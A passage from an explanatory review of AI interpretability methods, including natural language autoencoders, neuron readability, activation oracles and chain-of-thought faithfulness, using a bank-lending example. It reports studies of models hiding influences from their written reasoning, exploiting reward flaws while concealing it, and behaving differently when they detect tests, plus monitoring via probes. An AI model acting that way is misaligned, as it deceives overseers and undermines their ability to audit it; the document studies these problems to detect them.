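The two tools that helped are also among those that require the least computation, since neither needs a trained dictionary. They helped most when there were few examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points, both for models without explanations and for those with false ones.

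Relevance patching helped more with identifying the fields in the rule than with predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues measured identification with an *F1 score*, which is high only if the examiner names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4. With rules that used four fields, the score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Always giving the more common answer could be nearly as accurate. The examiner could often identify which fields mattered, but not the thresholds or how the fields combined. That might be enough for the refused applicant's letter, but not for a bank examiner.

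### Why most of the tools failed

To find out what each tool responded to, Zhong and colleagues analyzed the scores it gave to five fields in the car-buying models. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field it was, how much on the field's value, and how much on whether the field was part of the hidden rule, which is what an examiner needs the scores to show.

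For relevance patching, membership in the rule accounted for a further 56% of the variation after the other two influences were removed. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and at most about 2% for the logit lens and the autoencoders. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. For instance, a car's colour might get a high score in every model, whether or not the model used colour to decide. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients follow the decision, while most of the other tools mainly reflect the model's representation of its input. The bank analyst's list of active items could likewise include items that the model didn't use to decide.

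They also gave an AI agent, Claude Code, about 25 hours and $600 to design a better examiner. It tried 78 variants, including many that used autoencoder features, attention patterns and other internal activations. The best one predicted the car-buying models with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and the improvement was smaller on the other models. The agent found no new source of information inside the models.

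Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that small models with artificial rules and labelled fields may not resemble real systems, and that a real examiner could choose which cases to test. The accuracy figures depend partly on how well GPT-5.1 could use a tool's output. They argue that failure in such a simple setting is still worrying because real audits are harder.

That argument is more convincing for examining simple decision rules than for a dictionary's other possible uses. Every hidden rule in the test depended on fields stated in the input, which suits tools that score the input. Scoring the words can't show an auditor a concept that never appears in the text, such as an intention to deceive. The autoencoders and transcoders also came from a collection Google had already built for Gemma, so they may have lacked features for rules the models learned later.

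Another result limits how much of relevance patching's accuracy can be credited to looking inside the models. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that had no access to the models' internals and did nearly as well. Given only that the rule was a small decision tree, it took a majority vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It predicted 77.1% of the answers of the models without explanations. For the models with false explanations, it predicted 78.5%, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching.

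### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Researchers developed autoencoders and transcoders because they believed single neurons were too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He presents his new position as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study a network's own parts without first training a second network to translate them.

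Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers first described the problem. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things, which superposition predicts they would.

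For language models, the main evidence is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each side a *pole*. About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on a different model.

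In this account, most of the apparent mixtures come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation the analyst includes. The "diy" neuron also shows the risk in this kind of judgement. People are good at finding connections after the fact, and a plausible explanation of a neuron may not match what it does. The essay's comparison with 2023 would be stronger if someone had applied the same definition and tools to the old and new models.

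### Testing the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, replaced some of this judgement with experiments on a larger Qwen model. Its MLP blocks consist of many groups of neurons, called *experts*, and only a few experts process each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

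They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A second model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. In another test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. The test provides much better evidence than a convincing label because it checks whether the description matches what the neuron contributes to the model.

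Two of the figures are less impressive than they look. The 95% comes from distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easy if the neuron responds to a subject as specific as Colorado. The 2.9% rise in loss is misleadingly small, as similar figures for autoencoders are. On the invented curve used above, an increase from 2.0 to 2.058 would correspond to training the model with about a third of the compute. That is still a much smaller reduction than Bushnaq estimated for a single autoencoder.

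*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon tested whether the result holds for 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token if loss could rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so larger models look cleaner by that measure. But the number of neurons kept rose about twentyfold, because larger models have far more of them. Even in Tigges and colleagues' model, the strongest 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons in every layer. In a model with 40 layers, explaining one token would involve 12,800 neuron activations, each with its own description.

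*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports the idea that single neurons can be understood by looking at what they add to the vector. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

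### What the critics dispute

The best-known objections are about how much can be concluded from readable neurons. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no reason to revise the general outlook for interpretability. According to the subheading of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda's complaint is that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

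Potts's charge was fairer in October than it is now, because experiments that others can repeat have since followed the essay. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two measure different things. A researcher could know the main function of almost every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce a refusal. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some readers have taken the claims too far.

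Nanda's reaction also reflects a change of strategy at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works directly on specific safety problems and judges its methods by measured results.

By that standard, single neurons have had some success. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A bank could use that comparison to look for changes after it fine-tunes a model for lending.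 To use neurons in its letter to the refused applicant, the bank would still have to show that the ones it names determined the decision.

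## Translating internal states into sentences

An analyst working with labelled neurons and dictionary items has to combine thousands of short notes. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead describes an activation in a few sentences of English. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in May 2026. The descriptions usually get the subject of a text roughly right, and they have helped researchers find a fault in a Claude model's training data. But most of their specific statements are false or have no support in the text.

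### A round trip through English

Suppose the bank's language model has just read an application and is about to answer "no". An analyst copies the vector *h* from one layer at the last token. The *verbaliser*, a modified copy of the bank's model, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description *z*. The *reconstructor*, a second copy that keeps only the layers up to the one *h* came from, reads *z* and outputs a vector *ĥ*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimise the average of

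‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

over activations from a large body of text. They report the result as the share of variance reconstructed, which is the R² of the round trip. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5 and the round trip gives 0.15, the share is 70%.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

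Unmodified copies of the model are a bad starting point because they have never received an activation in place of a word, and they produce nonsense when they do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were informed guesses about the activations. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The share was 30–40% after this initial training, and further training raised it to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting from the initial wording helped keep the descriptions readable.

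### Why false sentences can score well

The objective does not require the description to be true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the applicant is a dentist" whenever debts are high and "the applicant is a plumber" whenever they are low. The reconstructor can learn this convention and recover the debt information perfectly, although no applicant is a dentist or a plumber. The verbaliser can also add that the applicant grew up in Ohio. If the reconstructor ignores that sentence, the error stays the same, so training does not penalise the addition.

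Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but that the description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

Both problems occur in experiments. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, as one might change "dentist" to "plumber". The original descriptions reconstructed the activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made the reconstruction noticeably worse only about 2% of the time. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test failed to detect most cases of a topic known to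 be in the activation. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended mainly on the gist.

Dingeto found private codes in a simpler setting, with small models trained on template stories and advertisements whose true content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of that wording but still relied on the true claims, which suggests that the code was specific to the two models trained together.

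Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which is evidence against codes that depend on word order or phrasing. These tests would not detect the dentist code, because a French translation would still call the applicant a dentist.

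The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation always has length 1 and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero. The lowest possible expected error is 2 minus twice the length of that average, so it stays at 2. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a different reward. Its method, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, the reconstructor can infer from "east or west" that the original points east.

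### How many of the statements are true

Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so researchers mostly check the descriptions against the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and judge each one. According to Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who studied the method in July 2026, 64% of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of those giving details. The errors were usually related to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention.

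A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In one test, a language model judged whether the source text supported each claim. In the other, it saw only the description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. The table gives both results as percentages.

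| Model explained | NLA | Correct continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anthropic's release | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated training | 97.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Anthropic's release | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Repeated training | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Repeated training | 96.0 | 81.3 |
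| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4 | 72.8 |

A description can therefore be very informative and still be mostly wrong. One source text gave the real name of the singer with the stage name Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified the topic as someone's real name, but gave the name first as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could easily use this description to pick the right continuation, but would still get the name wrong.

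The percentages in the last column may overstate the problem somewhat. A correct statement about the model's prediction of what comes next, or about a tentative inference it has made, could count as unsupported because the text doesn't contain it. This does not explain invented names and quotations.

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In Lek and colleagues' runs, the descriptions became more useful for prediction as reconstruction improved, but unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and largely avoided the increase in unsupported claims, though well over half of its claims were still unsupported.

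Zhang and Turner, whose study Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial guesses. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and altered the summaries used at the start. When every summary ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, training removed that sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Such useless additions take up space that the verbaliser could use for informative text.

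False summaries were much harder to remove. Zhang and Turner told Claude to write summaries in which every statement about the text was false. They trained one NLA from those summaries and another from normal ones, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the descriptions of 1,000 new texts. The NLA trained from false summaries reconstructed 68% of the variance, and the other reconstructed 70%. Only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The second NLA's figure had been 21% at the start of this training.

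One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to lie. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached 67%. Zhang and Turner used a single small model and less data than Anthropic. A larger share of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were true, even though it reconstructed only 61% of the variance. Better models may therefore give more truthful descriptions, but a developer can't tell from the reconstruction score whether they do.

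### Editing a description and feeding it back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually went on to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors, Δ, to the model's own activation:

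*h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The change worked cleanly only about half the time.

This edit may simply have made words about mice more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, and adding the resulting difference to the activation, produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The behaviour was fragile, though, and did not reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

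Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model responds as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. On either reading, the experiment tests only the part of the description that changed. The edit to the couplet's description succeeded even though the description also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

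### Audits of Claude models

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA descriptions referred to the language before the message mentioned vodka and well before the reply began. When "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

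In another test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and circuit tracing supported this account. In both cases, the NLA provided a hypothesis, but most of the evidence for it came from a different method.

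It is harder to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. This matters to developers because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but less than 1% of real conversations.

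The flags also became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a "this is a test" direction, and tended to become less common when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. So the measure responds to something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts and not a belief about being tested, since either would produce the same pattern. The percentages also don't estimate how often the model suspects a test, because they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model did in its own written remarks.

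In an *auditing game*, researchers already know what the auditor is trying to find. In this one, they had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor with an NLA identified the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

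The improvement is large in relative terms, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention the motive. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned as well as on the activation it was given. A clue from that learned knowledge could still help an auditor, but it is weak evidence about what the model was computing at that moment.

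### Predicting what would change an answer

The refused applicant needs to know what caused the refusal. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs help answer such questions. Its system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to mostly real user prompts, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigators renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

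They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, Opus could also use an NLA, an activation oracle (a related tool described below) or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The tools also did not help when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, or when another Claude model had optimised the prompts overnight.

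The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. In the bank's case, a description might mention high debts and a likely refusal, leaving the analyst to guess whether the debts were the reason. Running the model on an application with lower debts would answer that directly. A full CHIVE investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1–2.

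This is consistent with the auditing game, where an auditor could win by finding a description of the one hidden motive that researchers had trained into the model. Most ordinary behaviour has no single description like that to find.

### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* answers a specific question about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Its developers train it on questions whose answers they know from the context, and often also on predicting the text around an activation. According to Anthropic, oracles can uncover knowledge that developers have trained a model to conceal. One oracle identified a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never say.

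An oracle suits an analyst who already knows what to ask, but the question can influence the answer. If the bank asks whether the model considered the applicant's nationality, the oracle may produce a convincing "yes" regardless of what the activation contains. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian was more informative, because nobody would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.6 believed an English-speaking user was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%.

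*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and invented details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes came from recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes that recovery an explicit first step, in which the system reconstructs the source text from the activation. A separate model then answers questions about the reconstruction. This method recovered the gist up to 17 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and details up to 9 points more often. Its answers are easier to check, but an analyst at the bank already has the application and wants to know what the model did with it.

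### Cost and practical use

An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation. Because the verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, explaining a token takes roughly 500 times as much computing as processing it. Describing every token of a 200-token loan application would mean generating 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, the stage after the initial summaries took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. An NLA seems to keep working after developers fine-tune the model, so the bank might not need a new one for each version.

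Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods. At the bank, an analyst might sample a few hundred tokens from refused applications and notice that the descriptions keep referring to the applicants' nationality. The analyst could then change only the names on those applications and run them again. If the decisions changed, the reruns would give the bank good evidence of discrimination.

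Even if the descriptions never mention nationality, the model may still have used it. The NLA reads only one layer and misses 20–40% of the variance there, so it may miss the information that decided the case. The bank also could not copy its reasons for a refusal from a description, because US law requires those reasons to be accurate and an NLA can make up a debt, just as it made up the name Kristopher Ellis.

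## Written reasoning and reasoning in hidden states

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The bank could read this *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, to learn why its model refused an applicant, instead of using a separate tool. But written reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, and it takes time and computing to produce. Some researchers therefore train models to reason in their activations instead, and use a decoder to recover the steps. This has worked for school arithmetic in small models, mostly when the model's answer was right.

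Written reasoning differs from a post hoc explanation because the model writes it before the answer. Suppose the bank's model writes that the applicant pays $1,800 a month on her debts out of a monthly income of $4,000, a ratio of 45%, and then answers "no". Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the refusal can depend on the 45%. But it doesn't have to, because the model still has the whole application in its input. The model also may not mention everything that influenced its answer.

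### The hint test

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint that should not affect the answer. They first ask a question without the hint and record the answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The acknowledgement rate is

(switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one).

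The bank could run this test by adding a line to an approved application saying that a senior underwriter would refuse it. If the model now refuses the application and writes only about the applicant's debts, its written reasoning leaves out what changed the decision.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes the history of testing whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased questions in several ways, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on *reasoning models*, which developers train by trial and error to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out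 the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to check whether the models acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for key phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method counted as acknowledged.

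| Hint | Claude's judgement | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
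| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The methods' results differ most for the professor, probably because a phrase search counts any mention, even a passing one before the model gives other grounds for its answer. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate by the phrase search but came seventh by Claude's judgement, where rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

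With Claude as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice the rate in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model itself may have changed. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends heavily on the test, so the bank could not use a published rate to estimate how often its own model leaves out a reason.

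Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer shown to users separately for key words. The words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint but suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an option and not to explain it. Either way, a bank that sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

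### When leaving out a hint matters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Like other explanations, it can leave something out without being wrong. But the bank's letter must include the principal reasons, and the underwriter's remark was one of them if it turned an approval into a refusal.

Some written reasoning is also false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although a hint demonstrably affected their answers.

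Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that readily acknowledges a stolen answer key might still omit an applicant's nationality from its written reasoning, so the bank would have to test the influences it is worried about.

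Incomplete reasoning can still help someone looking for signs of misconduct. Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor can learn a lot from reasoning that is only correlated with dangerous behaviour. But activations may contain the same information earlier. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the full text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

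### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Reasoning can pass the hint test even if the model never needed it to reach its answer. Researchers check for this by changing the text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. The bank could change "45%" to "25%" in its model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still refuses, the ratio in the text probably did not decide the case.

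In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on an answer. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point, made the model answer immediately (*forced answering*), and had a second language model report whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

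On questions that mainly required recalling facts, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three began with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

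Boppana and colleagues call the text *performative* when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Such text is a rationale for an answer already reached, though it may still be accurate, since someone who remembers a fact can also give good reasons for it. An early answer could also be a first guess that the model goes on to check. They found signs of real checking, because the models backtracked or changed course almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

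Performative text wastes computing. Stopping the model's reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. If the bank's model can decide a clear case as soon as it has read the application, its written reasoning for that case is probably closer to a rationale for a decision already made.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares the written reasoning with the model's computation more closely. The tool translates the activations in each layer into words at every token of the reasoning. A classifier then uses this record to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. If the bank used this tool, it would be adding explanations to a model that already writes out its reasoning.

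### Feeding a hidden state back

If the model doesn't need all the text, its developers may prefer to avoid the cost of generating it. In *latent reasoning*, the model still goes through intermediate steps but doesn't write them out. A decoder that recovers those steps would then provide both efficiency and transparency.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known method, Coconut. A language model normally turns the vector *h* from its last layer, its *hidden state*, into scores for every token and picks one. It then looks up that token's own vector and uses it as the next input:

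*h* → scores → token → token's vector → next input.

Coconut skips the middle of this chain and uses *h* itself as the next input. Hao and colleagues call each vector fed back this way a *continuous thought*. After a fixed number of these, a marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer. A token chosen from 250,000 carries at most 18 bits of information, while a vector of 2,000 numbers can carry far more. Such a vector could in principle represent several possible next steps at once.

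The model learns this in stages, starting with problems that have written solutions. Next, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step, then more replace the second, until no written steps remain. Training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text, so a continuous thought need not represent the step it replaced. The gradual schedule is essential. When Hao and colleagues skipped it, the model solved 14.4% of a set of school arithmetic problems, slightly fewer than a model trained to answer without any reasoning.

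A second method, which Shen, Yan and colleagues introduced in *CODI* (2025), trains written and latent reasoning together. It minimises

α · (loss on written reasoning) + β · (loss on latent reasoning) + γ · (difference between the two at a key token).

The last term pulls the model's activations at one important token towards the values they have after written reasoning.

### Savings and accuracy

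With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut took 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem and answered 34.1% correctly. Written reasoning took 0.26 seconds and answered 42.9% correctly. The bank would save about two thirds of the time but lose nearly nine percentage points of accuracy.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, retrained both kinds of latent model and compared them with models that write out their reasoning and models that answer directly. The puzzles in the table are from ProsQA, which requires the model to follow a chain of statements about invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus"). The token counts include the answer.

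| Model | Reasoning | Arithmetic solved (%) | Tokens | Puzzles solved (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 16.8 | 3.2 | 76.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | Written | 41.6 | 31.0 | 74.2 | 51.6 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 33.1 | 9.2 | 98.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.2 | 12.3 | 81.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama 1B | None | 30.1 | 4.2 | 87.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 1B | Written | 59.4 | 29.7 | 95.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama 1B | Coconut | 35.7 | 10.2 | 97.6 | 14.7 |
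| Llama 1B | CODI | 56.0 | 13.2 | 99.0 | 17.7 |

On arithmetic, CODI uses less than half as many tokens as written reasoning. Its accuracy is about the same with GPT-2 and 3.4 points lower with Llama. On the puzzles, both methods beat written reasoning.

### Whether the latent steps do anything

A decoder can explain an answer only if the answer depends on the steps it decodes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested for this dependence by ending the latent reasoning early. On the puzzles and a second set of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers stopped changing.

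In another test, they replaced each latent vector with the average for its position, which removes anything specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic problems changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic it fell by 6 to 32 points, so the latent steps did matter there.

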